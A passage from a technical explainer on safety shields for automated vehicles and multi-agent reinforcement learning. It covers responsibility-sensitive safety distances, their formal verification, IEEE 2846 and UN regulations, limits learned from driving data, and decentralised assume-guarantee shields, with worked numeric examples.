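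d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v′²/(2B)

If this is negative, any gap will do.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot touch earlier. If the follower starts out slower, the gap grows until the speeds are equal. After that, the leader loses speed faster, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

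This argument needs b to be smaller than B, which Hasuo calls crucial. Suppose instead that the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, while the leader is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 m, but the follower closes in by 12.5 m before the speeds match, so the cars collide while both are still moving. A designer who uses a high b for a robotic car with very good brakes therefore has to check that the formula still applies.

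Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The follower travels 21 m during the response time and reaches 22 m/s. It needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop, while the leader stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. Changing one parameter at a time gives the following distances.

| Parameters | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
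| As above | 56.5 m |
| Leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Leader may stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m |

The last row uses example values that Hasuo quotes. With these values, a faster response shortens the distance far more than a milder assumption about the leader does, and it requires no extra trust in the other driver.

If the shield assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² but the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is about 8.3 m too short in the worst case, and the follower hits the stationary leader at about 8.2 m/s (29 km/h). In this worst case, the follower accelerates for the whole one-second response time and then brakes no harder than 4 m/s². If it only holds its speed during that second, it stops with about 3 m to spare.

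### Dangerous situations and the proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the minimum distance. The follower may drive in any way until the situation becomes dangerous, and then it must make the proper response. For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than a, and after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off. The leader only has to avoid braking harder than B.

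They prove by induction that a follower that does this never hits the leader:

1. The follower starts from rest in a situation that is not dangerous.
2. As long as the situation is not dangerous, the cars cannot collide, because a collision requires a gap of zero and the situation becomes dangerous before that.
3. If the situation becomes dangerous, the gap at that moment equals d, and the follower begins the proper response. By the calculation of d, it either regains a safe distance or stops before it reaches the leader.
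4. If it regains a safe distance, the argument returns to step 2. If it stops, it waits until the situation is safe before setting off, and the argument again returns to step 2.

The leader's braking limit matters only in step 3. If the leader brakes harder than B then, it stops in less than v′²/(2B), and the proof does not show that the follower will stop behind it. The leader can brake harder than B while the gap is still large without invalidating the proof, provided it is back within the limit when the situation becomes dangerous. The follower recalculates d from the leader's new speed and has to respond sooner. This agrees with Fisac and colleagues' general result that an assumption about the other agent needs to hold only at the edge of the safe set.

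The leader could also stop almost instantly by hitting something. Hasuo's example is a leader struck by a comet. The model excludes such events, and the follower is not held responsible for the resulting crash.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their version relies on one inequality that stays true throughout:

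x + v²/(2b) ≤ x′ + v′²/(2B)

Here x and x′ are the positions of the follower and the leader. The left-hand side is where the follower would stop if it braked at b, and the right-hand side is where the leader would stop if it braked at B. In the worked example this requires a gap of only 25 m. The other 31.5 m is a reserve for the response time.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is minimal, since any smaller gap allows a collision even if both cars follow the rules. A designer can therefore reduce it only by changing the formula's parameters. However, the formula accounts only for braking. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult test scenarios, points out that a car that cannot brake in time may still avoid a collision by braking and steering together. A good driver could thus often escape a situation that the model classifies as dangerous.

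### Checking each neighbour separately

In the earlier road game, a car between two others could have no safe action, because one check required it to brake and the other required it to accelerate. This cannot happen under the rule for following another car, which always makes the car behind responsible for keeping a safe gap. Each check only limits how much the shielded car may accelerate, so obeying the strictest limit satisfies every check. Computation grows linearly with the number of neighbours, whereas in a joint worst-case game it grows exponentially.

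This advantage depends on the exact wording of the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a small change: also requiring a leader to speed up slightly when a car approaches fast from behind. A car with a braking car in front and a fast one behind would then have contradictory duties, and the shield would have to consider all the cars together.

If every car makes the proper response, the induction applies to every pair, so no two cars collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and extend it to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. Hasuo compares the rules to a contract. Each car's safety proof relies on the others behaving responsibly, so the designer must also prove that the car's own proper response is responsible behaviour that others can rely on.

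### Lanes, junctions and hidden road users

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The safe sideways distance allows for both cars accelerating towards each other during the response time and then slowing their sideways movement. It includes a small margin because no car drives perfectly straight.

The required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If a car catches up with another in the same lane, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, and the car behind must brake. If a car moves over with too little room in front of its neighbour, the sideways distance became unsafe last, and the car must stop moving over. The second rule follows from this, because a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible if the manoeuvre ends in a crash.

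When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake. With the numbers from the worked example, each needs 81.5 m to stop, so the minimum distance is 163 m. The original model allows a different braking rate for each car, because the one on the wrong side should brake harder.

At a junction, a car with priority may drive on normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering its path. Priority does not entitle it to hit anyone, so a driver with a green light and enough room has to brake for a car stuck in the junction after its own light has turned red. A pedestrian standing in a residential street might set off in any direction, so a car has to be able to stay clear of the space around them. With a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that space has a radius of only 50 cm, because the pedestrian is expected to stop as well.

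Hidden road users make a worst-case assumption especially impractical. A car joining a main road from behind a building can never rule out a hidden car approaching at enormous speed, so under that assumption it could never pull out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that hidden road users keep within speed limits that depend on the location and on who has priority, but it must still drive slowly enough to be safe against anyone who keeps to those limits.

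A car may also assume that the driver in front is responding properly to whatever is ahead of them. Otherwise it would have to allow for a stationary car hidden by the one in front. At 30 m/s, with braking at 10 m/s², this would require a gap of about 45 m, and motorway drivers often keep much less. But if the car in front swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the car behind may be unable to avoid hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear who is responsible in this case, because the following car relied on a permitted assumption and the car that swerved was not involved in the collision.

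### What the formal versions found missing

Several groups have translated the model into formal logic, which shows where the original wording is incomplete. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) wrote a specification for cars on a straight road and noted that the original model gives a car time to respond but assumes that it knows the speeds and positions of other cars instantly. They argue informally that cars can crash if they use the original distances with delayed observations.

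In the worked example, if the follower's information is half a second old and the follower then needs a full second to respond, it starts braking after 1.5 seconds, and the minimum distance rises from 56.5 m to 73.4 m. Adding the age of the information to ρ seems enough for one car following another, but Roohi and colleagues say that any repair would need a formal proof. They also doubt that a minimum distance always exists unless the rules limit speed and acceleration at all times.

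Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, define ρ as the whole time from sensor input to control output. They apply the model to cars that send some of their computation to a remote server over a wireless network, which makes the response slower and more variable. Suppose the response takes 1 second with the server and 0.5 seconds with the car's own computer, and switching between them takes 0.1 seconds. With the other values from the worked example, the car may use the server freely when the gap is at least 56.5 m. Between 43.5 and 56.5 m, a state they call "guarded", it may still use the server but has to prepare its own computer to take over. Below 43.5 m, it switches back and makes the proper response. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car, and report better safety than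 earlier methods for using remote computation. With this method, the guarantee also depends on the assumed delays being right.

Delay also affects who is to blame. Two cars that receive information at different times may disagree about when a situation became dangerous, and so about what each should have done. Roohi and colleagues left open whether every accident has at least one responsible party. They also found that the original rules, read literally, forbid a following car that has stopped in a dangerous situation from ever moving forward again, and they removed this restriction.

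Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, used deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions. They considered the rules about limited visibility and avoidable accidents too vague to formalise. They found the right-of-way rule incomplete because it forbids drivers to take priority without requiring anyone to give it. Four cars at a crossing could obey it by waiting forever, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a duty for the group to let somebody go. Under their first formal version of the rule, a car skidding into a junction and unable to stop would also have been obliged to make everyone else give way.

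Their most serious criticism is that the pairwise checks consider only collisions involving the car itself, so the car can contribute to a collision between two others. For example, if it brakes repeatedly for no reason, the car behind has to brake too, and a third car may run into the second. In their logic, choosing not to avoid contributing to an accident is the same as contributing to it, so they conclude that the model permits something it should forbid. This is a fair objection to the rules as a full account of responsible driving, but it weakens the "utopia" proof less, because the third car would have kept enough distance if it had followed the rules.

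The proofs are also less complete for sideways motion than for following. Strauss and Mitsch verified the distances for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other, but left the sideways rules for future work. The lengthwise proofs do not directly apply to sideways motion because a car can change its sideways direction without first stopping.

### Blame and safety

The obvious objection to the model is that a blameless car can still crash. Roohi and colleagues note that a car that follows the rules is blameless by definition, since under the model, a driver is responsible only for breaking them. Being blameless does little to protect a car's passengers if the car ahead brakes harder than the rules allow and the two collide. According to Hasuo, expecting zero accidents is unrealistic because other drivers, especially human ones, may not follow the rules.

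The model's developers reply that absolute safety is impossible in traffic, as the boxed-in car shows. They also argue that the model does not let a car ignore other people's mistakes, because the fifth rule requires the car to avoid any accident it can.

The precise version of the fifth rule is weaker than it sounds. It applies once a situation is dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond properly. The shielded car then predicts that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking as they are now, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision and restores a safe distance. If such a manoeuvre exists and does not conflict with the proper response to anyone else, the car must carry it out. However, the prediction may be wrong or no suitable manoeuvre may exist, so the rule requires an effort without guaranteeing that it will succeed. It also does not require the car to keep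 away from someone who is driving erratically but has not yet created a dangerous situation. (A later section compares other ways of responding to a rule-breaker.)

The reply seems right about what can be proved, but the car's safety also depends on how often other drivers exceed the assumed limits, which the proof does not cover. The choice of limits has legal consequences too. Hasuo explains that manufacturers want a clear boundary to their responsibility because open-ended liability discourages them from selling automated cars. Assuming milder behavior from other drivers lets a car follow more closely and shifts some of the blame from the manufacturer to those drivers. This is a good reason for regulators to set the limits, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose.

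### Tests with learned driving policies

The safe distances can also be used to train a driving policy. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses them to measure risk in a reinforcement learner's reward, which is lower when the learner drives too close to others. This may teach the learner to drive more safely, but it can still choose a dangerous action if the expected reward is high enough, whereas a shield would block that action regardless of the reward.

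Strauss and Mitsch derived a monitor from their verified model that checks whether the model permits a controller's decisions. In a simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that moment, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision that followed.

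Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of the model as a shield in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. They added a shield to TransFuser v6, a neural network that learned to drive by imitation and uses cameras, lidar and radar. The shield leaves the network unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that satisfies five limits, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and hard steering at speed.

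The obstacle limit uses a version of the following distance that leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the numbers from the worked example, it requires 45 m instead of 56.5 m. Leaving out this acceleration is partly justified because the shield also blocks the accelerator whenever an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away. The limit applies only to obstacles in a corridor around the network's planned path, so the car does not brake for vehicles parked at the kerb or oncoming traffic on a bend. If the network is steering around an obstacle, the shield narrows the corridor so that it does not block the manoeuvre.

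In two sets of simulated driving tests that emphasise rare situations, the shield raised the success rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The extra caution did not change the overall driving score. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also report that the shield nearly halved the loss of performance in unfamiliar scenes.

These are large gains for a component that needs no training, but even in the best case almost half of the safety-critical collisions remained. The main results combine all five limits, so they do not show how much the following distance contributed. The shield also takes the planned path and most of its information about the scene from the network it is meant to check. Its radar check can detect solid objects the network does not recognise, but if the planned path is wrong, the shield may check the wrong area for obstacles. The original proof does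 not cover such errors, because it assumes that the car knows where the others are and how fast they are moving.

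## Where to set the limits of reasonable behaviour

The safety proof for a car following another holds for any braking limit the designer assumes for the leader, as long as the follower is assumed to brake less hard. The designer therefore can't use the proof to choose the limit, but the choice determines how often real drivers will brake harder than the limit and how much road each car takes up.

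When the engineering association IEEE (2022) looked for precedents in January 2022, it found only two in regulation. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². UN rules for automated lane keeping treat the car's own braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, which IEEE interpreted as a judgement about what the car should normally expect. The table below shows the minimum following distance calculated from each of these numbers and two others. Both cars drive at 20 m/s, and the other values come from the earlier worked example. The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

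| Hardest braking assumed for the leader | Minimum distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 41.5 m | 1,550 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| Instant stop | 81.5 m | 830 |

Raising the assumed limit on the leader's braking from 5 to 10 m/s² reduces the traffic the lane carries by 30%. But if a car relies on the lower limit and the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the car can hit the stationary leader at 12.6 m/s (about 46 km/h). The choice of limit is partly a social one, because recordings of real traffic can show how often drivers brake that hard but not how many collisions people should accept in return for shorter queues.

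A car with fast sensors and brakes can be more cautious about other drivers, because a shorter response time reduces the distance it needs. With a response time of 0.3 seconds instead of 1 second, even the 10 m/s² limit requires only 39.1 m.

### The assumptions in IEEE 2846

In April 2022 IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated cars. Jack Weast of Intel, who chaired the working group, says in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the group asked what human drivers reasonably expect of one another. Some people in the industry had argued that only perfect safety was acceptable, but according to Weast that would limit automated cars to about 5 mph or keep them off the road.

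The standard describes common driving situations and, for each one, the quantities that a safety model has to limit. These examples come from IEEE's overview of the draft:

| Situation | Limits on the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving next to someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving with someone behind | Highest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
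| A person crossing the road | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| A junction with a blocked view | Hardest braking, highest acceleration, fastest change of direction |

The three limits for a road user behind are the ones that responsibility-sensitive safety sets for a following car. In the crossing and junction situations, however, the standard assumes that others may break traffic law by ignoring a signal or taking priority that isn't theirs.

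The standard names these quantities but leaves their values to developers. To help them choose, the working group reviewed 30 technical documents on how people move. Average pedestrian speeds at crossings and junctions ranged from 1.5 to 1.93 m/s. The maximum for a jaywalker was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in others, about as fast as the best sprinters ever run. In the earlier crossing example, the car needs 1.5 seconds to get clear. If the assumed maximum speed is 1.93 m/s, the car has to slow for anyone within 2.9 m of its path. That distance rises to 6.9 m at 4.6 m/s and 18.6 m at 12.4 m/s.

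IEEE defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition excludes a pedestrian who moves at 50 m/s. Children rarely run suddenly into the road, but they do so at a measurable rate, so someone still has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it.

IEEE has since supplemented the standard. Recommended practice 3321, published in April 2025, covers how to find values for the limits, how to update them as a situation develops, and, as IEEE (2024) describes, how to check them by analysing what the safety model does with them. Amendment 2846a followed in May 2026 and, according to IEEE (2022), adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE's working group excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety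 of the whole system.

Industry has most of the influence over this list. IEEE (2026) names eight companies with a vote in the working group, among them Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. These companies know a lot about traffic, but most of them benefit if their cars can drive less cautiously. Their influence matters less than it might because the standard makes each developer's assumptions explicit, so that a regulator or a court can question them, but doesn't set the numbers.

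### The competent and careful driver in UN rules

Regulators can avoid some assumptions by restricting where automated cars may drive. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the lane-keeping regulation mentioned above, was a first step of this kind. According to the amended text, which MarkLines reproduces, the original version allowed automated driving only up to 60 km/h. The road also had to have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and be closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so the car would rarely need an assumption about how fast a pedestrian can run.

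Cars that drive everywhere need a more general test. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), each manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures.

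The competent and careful driver is a standard of comparison that sets no numerical limits. A clarification proposed in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, taking national differences into account. They could use a model of a reference driver, a description of good behaviour, or a combination of approaches, and the guidance would not presume any of these to be better. Two manufacturers could therefore assume different braking limits for the same road and both comply.

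That flexibility seems sensible while nobody knows the best limits, but it lets manufacturers make the social decision in the safety cases they write. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars on the road and report the results. If those reports included how often other drivers exceeded the assumed limits, regulators could use them to correct any limits that were wrong.

The rules are still at an early stage. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that countries have to bring one of the two legal instruments, the global technical regulation, into force through their own laws. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the other, UN Regulation No. 185, in July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The forum may vote on the guidance in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)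 in March 2027.

### Learning the limits from highway driving

Another way to set the limits is to measure how careful drivers behave. What is reasonable depends on the situation, so the hardest braking and sharpest steering in a set of recordings would not be suitable limits everywhere. In one example, Leung and colleagues reduced a car's steering limit to 20% as the car went from its lowest speed to its highest, and raised its acceleration limit from 20% to 100%. They chose these numbers by hand to show the effect on the unsafe set, and suggested learning such relationships from data.

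*Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* does this for pairs of cars on a highway. The method assumes that safe drivers never get into a situation from which they could not avoid a collision, so they leave more room when they approach another car quickly. Let b measure the clearance between the cars. It is zero at the edge of an ellipse around one of the cars and positive outside it. Write ḃ for the rate at which the clearance changes and b̈ for the rate at which ḃ changes. With the simple linear form that worked best on the highway data, the cars' actions must satisfy

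b̈ + (p₁ + p₂) ḃ + p₁p₂ b ≥ 0

where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers to learn.

For example, suppose b is the gap in metres, and two cars 20 m apart are closing at 8 m/s. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, b̈ must be at least 8 − 5 = 3 m/s², so the cars must already be slowing their approach. If both are 1, b̈ must be at least 16 − 20 = −4 m/s², so the cars may still speed up their approach. Low values of p₁ and p₂ therefore describe cautious drivers, and high values describe drivers who react late.

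The fitting procedure penalises recorded actions that break the condition. It also penalises high values, because they would make almost any recorded action acceptable, and limits the influence of drivers who were far from any danger. The researchers first checked the procedure on simulated cars with known parameters that steered around a circular obstacle. Three of the four mathematical forms they tried reproduced the cars' behaviour closely.

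They then used demonstrations of highway traffic weaving, where cars cross into each other's lanes. They assumed that one car cannot observe the other's steering and acceleration, and had a neural network estimate the likely range of both. For the fit, they used the most dangerous action within three standard deviations of the network's average prediction.

The learned condition depends on both cars' actions, so the safety calculation has to divide the required response between them. In the example with p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, the 3 m/s² of braking has to come from one car or both. If the shielded car chose its action first, it could leave all of the braking to the other driver. The calculation therefore uses the reverse order described earlier, with the other driver moving first, which is provably at least as cautious. The rest of the calculation is a worst-case game on a grid with a two-second horizon.

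### Four safety models on the same traffic data

The same paper compares the learned model with three others: the unrestricted worst-case game, a model in which both cars brake as hard as they can and do not steer, and one in which both keep their current velocity. The braking model simplifies the ideas behind responsibility-sensitive safety and the Safety Force Field.

The first comparison covers a grid of possible states, with speeds from 15 to 30 m/s. The second uses NGSIM, a set of recordings from the US 101 highway in Los Angeles that contains no collisions. A negative safety value means the model classifies a state as unsafe.

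| Model | Grid states it treats as unsafe | Lowest value in NGSIM | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | 10.9% | −0.38 | 0.24 | 4.04 |
| Learned limits | 9.8% | −0.37 | 0.23 | 4.17 |
| Both cars brake | 11.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.52 |
| Constant velocity | 12.2% | −0.01 | 0.55 | 4.21 |

The learned limits narrow the unsafe set. The worst-case game can classify a car in the next lane as a danger because it might swerve at any moment, while the learned model predicts that nearby drivers will stay in their lanes. It also doesn't predict that a car approaching from behind will accelerate hard. Still, the unsafe share of the grid fell by only about a tenth, from 10.9% to 9.8%.

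The braking and constant-velocity models classify more of the grid as unsafe than the worst-case game does, even though they have no adversary, because they also prevent the shielded car from steering away from danger. However, about 1.5% of the grid is safe under these models but unsafe under the worst-case game.

In the recorded traffic, the braking model gave the highest values and rated every state as safe. The paper interprets this as too much optimism, but the data cannot confirm it, because no collisions occurred and a model that rated every possible state as safe would also have passed. The negative values from the other models do not prove them wrong either, since a driver who could have caused a collision may have chosen not to.

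The recordings provide little evidence that the learned limits would make a shield less restrictive in practice. In the closest encounters, where a shield would intervene, the learned and worst-case models gave almost the same values. They differed mainly in comfortable situations, where neither shield would intervene. The models were evaluated only on recordings and did not control a car.

### What uneventful driving leaves out

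The method learns from safe driving alone because recordings of accidents are rare and collecting them deliberately is impractical, though it can use unsafe examples if there are any. Without them, the data contain little information about what people do in an emergency. A driver who always keeps a large gap never has to brake at 9 m/s² on an ordinary journey, but may do so when a child runs into the road. If the limits come only from that driver's ordinary journeys, the assumed action set W will be too small in emergencies, when the shield needs it.

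More recordings help only slowly. If nobody brakes harder than the limit in 1,000 independent encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a car that has 10,000 such encounters a year would face harder braking about 30 times, though it would often have enough distance to avoid a collision.

Limits fitted to driving data can also permit bad habits. If someone drives much too close to the car in front but never crashes, their driving counts as a safe demonstration, and the fitted limits will allow it. Such limits may be useful for predicting what other drivers will do, but they are a poor standard for the shielded car's own driving.

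Leung and colleagues had pointed out earlier that recorded paths alone may not show how safe a situation was, whether a manoeuvre was acceptable, or what the driver should have done instead. They proposed asking people to judge recorded situations, mainly dangerous ones. Policymakers could list the types of situation to cover. They also suggested letting the limits depend on visibility and grip, since a speed that is reasonable on a dry road may be reckless in fog or on ice. These proposals would make the social decision explicit in the data, although people may disagree in their judgements.

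### Expecting only a mild evasive action

A designer can also assume much less about other people. Inala and colleagues argue that nobody can write down acceptable behaviour for every situation a robot might meet. Under "safety modulo fault", the looser rule introduced earlier, the designer specifies only a fallback action for the robot and a set of evasive actions for the person. People should be able to anticipate the fallback action, such as gentle braking in a straight line. The evasive actions might be braking at a certain rate or harder while steering in any direction within a limit.

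The person may do anything that leaves them a safe way out if the robot uses its fallback. If they no longer have a safe way out, they must take some action from the evasive set, but the shield does not need to predict which one. This assumption is close to the limit on "weakest braking" in IEEE 2846, and it requires far less of people than a full set of traffic rules.

Inala and colleagues check each proposed action as follows:

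1. Calculate the state after the proposed action.
2. From there, assume that the robot uses its fallback and the person takes any sequence of evasive actions. Calculate a set that contains every state the two could reach at each step.
3. Reject the proposal if any of these states is a collision.
4. After a fixed number of steps, approve the proposal only if both are certain to have stopped. Otherwise, use the fallback.

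The sets in step 2 may be larger than necessary, so the shield can reject a safe action, but it never approves one that is unsafe under the assumptions.

Suppose a robot car is about to enter a junction, and its fallback would leave it stopped across the lane of a driver approaching at 10 m/s. If the shield assumes the driver will brake at 2 m/s² or more, the driver can stop within 25 m, so the robot may enter when the driver is further away than that. If the shield assumes at least 4 m/s², the robot may enter when the driver is more than 12.5 m away. A worst-case shield cannot assume any braking, so it would let the robot enter only if it could clear the lane before the driver arrived.

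The proof assumes that the robot and the person both start at rest. Whenever the shield approves an action, they have a known way to stop safely. If the shield rejects the next proposal, the robot starts the fallback that the shield has just checked. The person doesn't have to follow the same plan. If they do something outside the evasive set, the assumptions imply that they still have their own safe way out, which takes the robot's braking into account.

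The researchers tested the shield in simulated merges, junction crossings and left turns across traffic. The robot's controller drove straight towards its goal and ignored people. For comparison, they built a planner by hand that heavily penalised collisions and predicted that people would keep their current velocity. In 100 simulations per task, with people who followed a standard model of pedestrian movement, the shielded robot was always safe. It was only slightly slower than the same robot without a shield and much faster than the hand-built planner, which was sometimes unsafe.

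Designers can also adapt the fallback to the road. In one further simulation, a robot on a highway pulled over instead of just braking, and was also always safe. In another, the robot's fallback was to drive through a junction and brake only after leaving it. With this fallback, the robot never blocked the junction but took slightly longer to reach its goal.

The results were worse with 18 real users, who controlled the other car with a keyboard. The researchers told them to put safety first but to try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded robot was much faster than the hand-built planner, but it was not always safe, and the planner was somewhat safer.

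The proof covers everyone who satisfies the assumptions, so some of these users must have broken them, unless the software had an error. The check assumes a person can start braking in the next time step, but real people need time to react. The users also risked no injury, so they may have driven more aggressively than they would on a road. Inala and colleagues also note that they had made the shield as aggressive as they could while keeping it safe with the simulated people, so its perfect record in those simulations was partly a result of the tuning. They suggest more conservative settings, tuned to data from real drivers, but those data would need to include enough emergencies to show how people react.

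## Shields that rely on each other's promises

Each robot can have its own shield. If one robot's shield blocks every action that would break a certain rule, the other robots' shields can assume that robot will follow the rule. A car that relies on human drivers to follow rules has no such guarantee, because people can't be fitted with shields.

Computer scientists call such a rule a promise or a guarantee. A contract is a set of promises, one for each agent. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the safety proof for each agent may assume that the other agents keep their promises.

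### Two agents and one unsafe combination

The single-lane bridge from earlier follows the minimal example by Adalat and colleagues. Its only unsafe joint action is (1,1), where both cars drive on. Suppose the team gets the highest reward from (1,0), where car 1 drives on and car 2 waits. If each car's shield guards against every action the other car might take, both cars have to wait, so only (0,0) remains.

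If car 2 promises always to play 0, car 1 may play either action. The set W of actions that car 1 assumes car 2 might take then contains only 0, and car 2's shield makes that assumption true.

A permanent promise would keep car 2 off the bridge forever. On a real bridge, car 2 could instead promise to wait until car 1 has left, and car 1 could promise not to come back while car 2 is crossing. Adalat and colleagues write promises in a logic that can express "until", but they left such promises out of the search in their experiments.

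One car has to give up an action because local shields do not communicate while the cars are driving. Each shield has its own list of permitted actions, and any combination of entries from the two lists can occur. The lists {0,1} for car 1 and {0} for car 2 produce (0,0) and (1,0). If both lists are {0,1}, they also produce the unsafe combination (1,1). No pair of lists produces exactly the three safe combinations, so excluding (1,1) always excludes at least one safe combination too.

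### One central shield

A central shield can allow all three. It treats the whole team as one player and solves the two-player safety game against everything the team does not control.

However, the agents have to coordinate at every step. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons. Whether an action is safe may depend on the others' simultaneous choices, for example if an even number of agents must pick it. The shield may also need information about the others' past actions. Suppose several agents control water valves and see only the flow, which sometimes stops by chance even when a valve is open. An agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether a valve is closed, so it may not know which state the shield is in.

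A central shield can also be very large. Melcer and colleagues' shield for just two agents on a grid had 71,130 states before they removed duplicate and unreachable states.

### Splitting the central shield

Melcer and colleagues turn a central shield into local ones that need no communication. For each state of the central shield and each observation, their algorithm builds the lists as follows:

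1. Pick any safe joint action and permit each agent its own part of it.
2. Take one further action of one agent and work out every new combination that permitting it would create.
3. Permit the action if all these combinations are safe and every agent can still tell which state the shield will be in next. Otherwise, reject it.
4. Repeat this for every remaining action of every agent.

At the bridge, the algorithm might start with (0,0). Permitting car 1 to drive on adds only (1,0), which is safe. Permitting car 2 to do the same would then add both (0,1) and the unsafe (1,1), so the algorithm rejects it. Car 1 gets what Melcer and colleagues call the "right of way". If the algorithm had started with (0,1), car 2 would have received it. The choice is arbitrary and ignores which car has more to gain.

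Splitting the central shield took away little of the agents' freedom in tests where two agents, each with five actions, had to swap places on a grid without colliding. The central shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions on average, and the split shields allowed 22.07. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Agents using either kind of shield never collided, while unshielded agents had up to 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes, depending on the map.

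Rewards were mostly similar, but with random starting positions the split shields scored lower than the central shield on two of the four maps (80 against 88, and 73 against 78). In a second environment, where agents had momentum and could not observe each other's speed, the split shields scored higher (80.5 against 70.8). Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that a central shield may be harder to learn with because it permits or forbids actions for reasons the agent cannot see, so the rules seem to keep changing.

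Splitting removes the need for communication, but somebody still has to compute the central shield first. For larger teams that may be impossible.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoided the central calculation in their 2024 work by putting the agents in order. Each agent may rely only on the promises of agents earlier in the order. In the usual notation, ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C ensures G as long as A holds. For three agents, the designer has to show

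⟨nothing⟩ agent 1 ⟨G₁⟩
⟨G₁⟩ agent 2 ⟨G₂⟩
⟨G₁ and G₂⟩ agent 3 ⟨G₃⟩

Agent 1 keeps its promise whatever the others do. Agent 2's assumption is therefore true, so agent 2 keeps its promise too, and then so does agent 3.

For the line of cars, the designer computes the shields from back to front. The rearmost car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap to the car ahead without any assumption about the other cars. The designer then deletes from the model every event in which the rearmost car hits the second one, and computes the second car's shield in the remaining model. The calculation for each car involves only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

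Using local shields instead of a central one reduced the computing time from over an hour to seconds. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, with gaps of up to 200 metres. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. With gaps of up to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. A local shield for the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds, and all nine followers in a line of ten cars could use copies of it.

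The shielded cars were trained one after another, with cost measured by the size of the gaps between them. Their cost fell to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for choosing permitted actions at random. MAPPO, a standard learning method for teams, was trained without a shield and reached 16,854 in its best run, but its cars followed so closely that they risked crashing. In a simulated chemical plant with ten storage tanks, computing the shields took less than a second, and the shielded agents' cost was 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded agents. One tank could not guarantee its customers' supply alone, so its shield relied on the upstream tanks' promises not to run dry.

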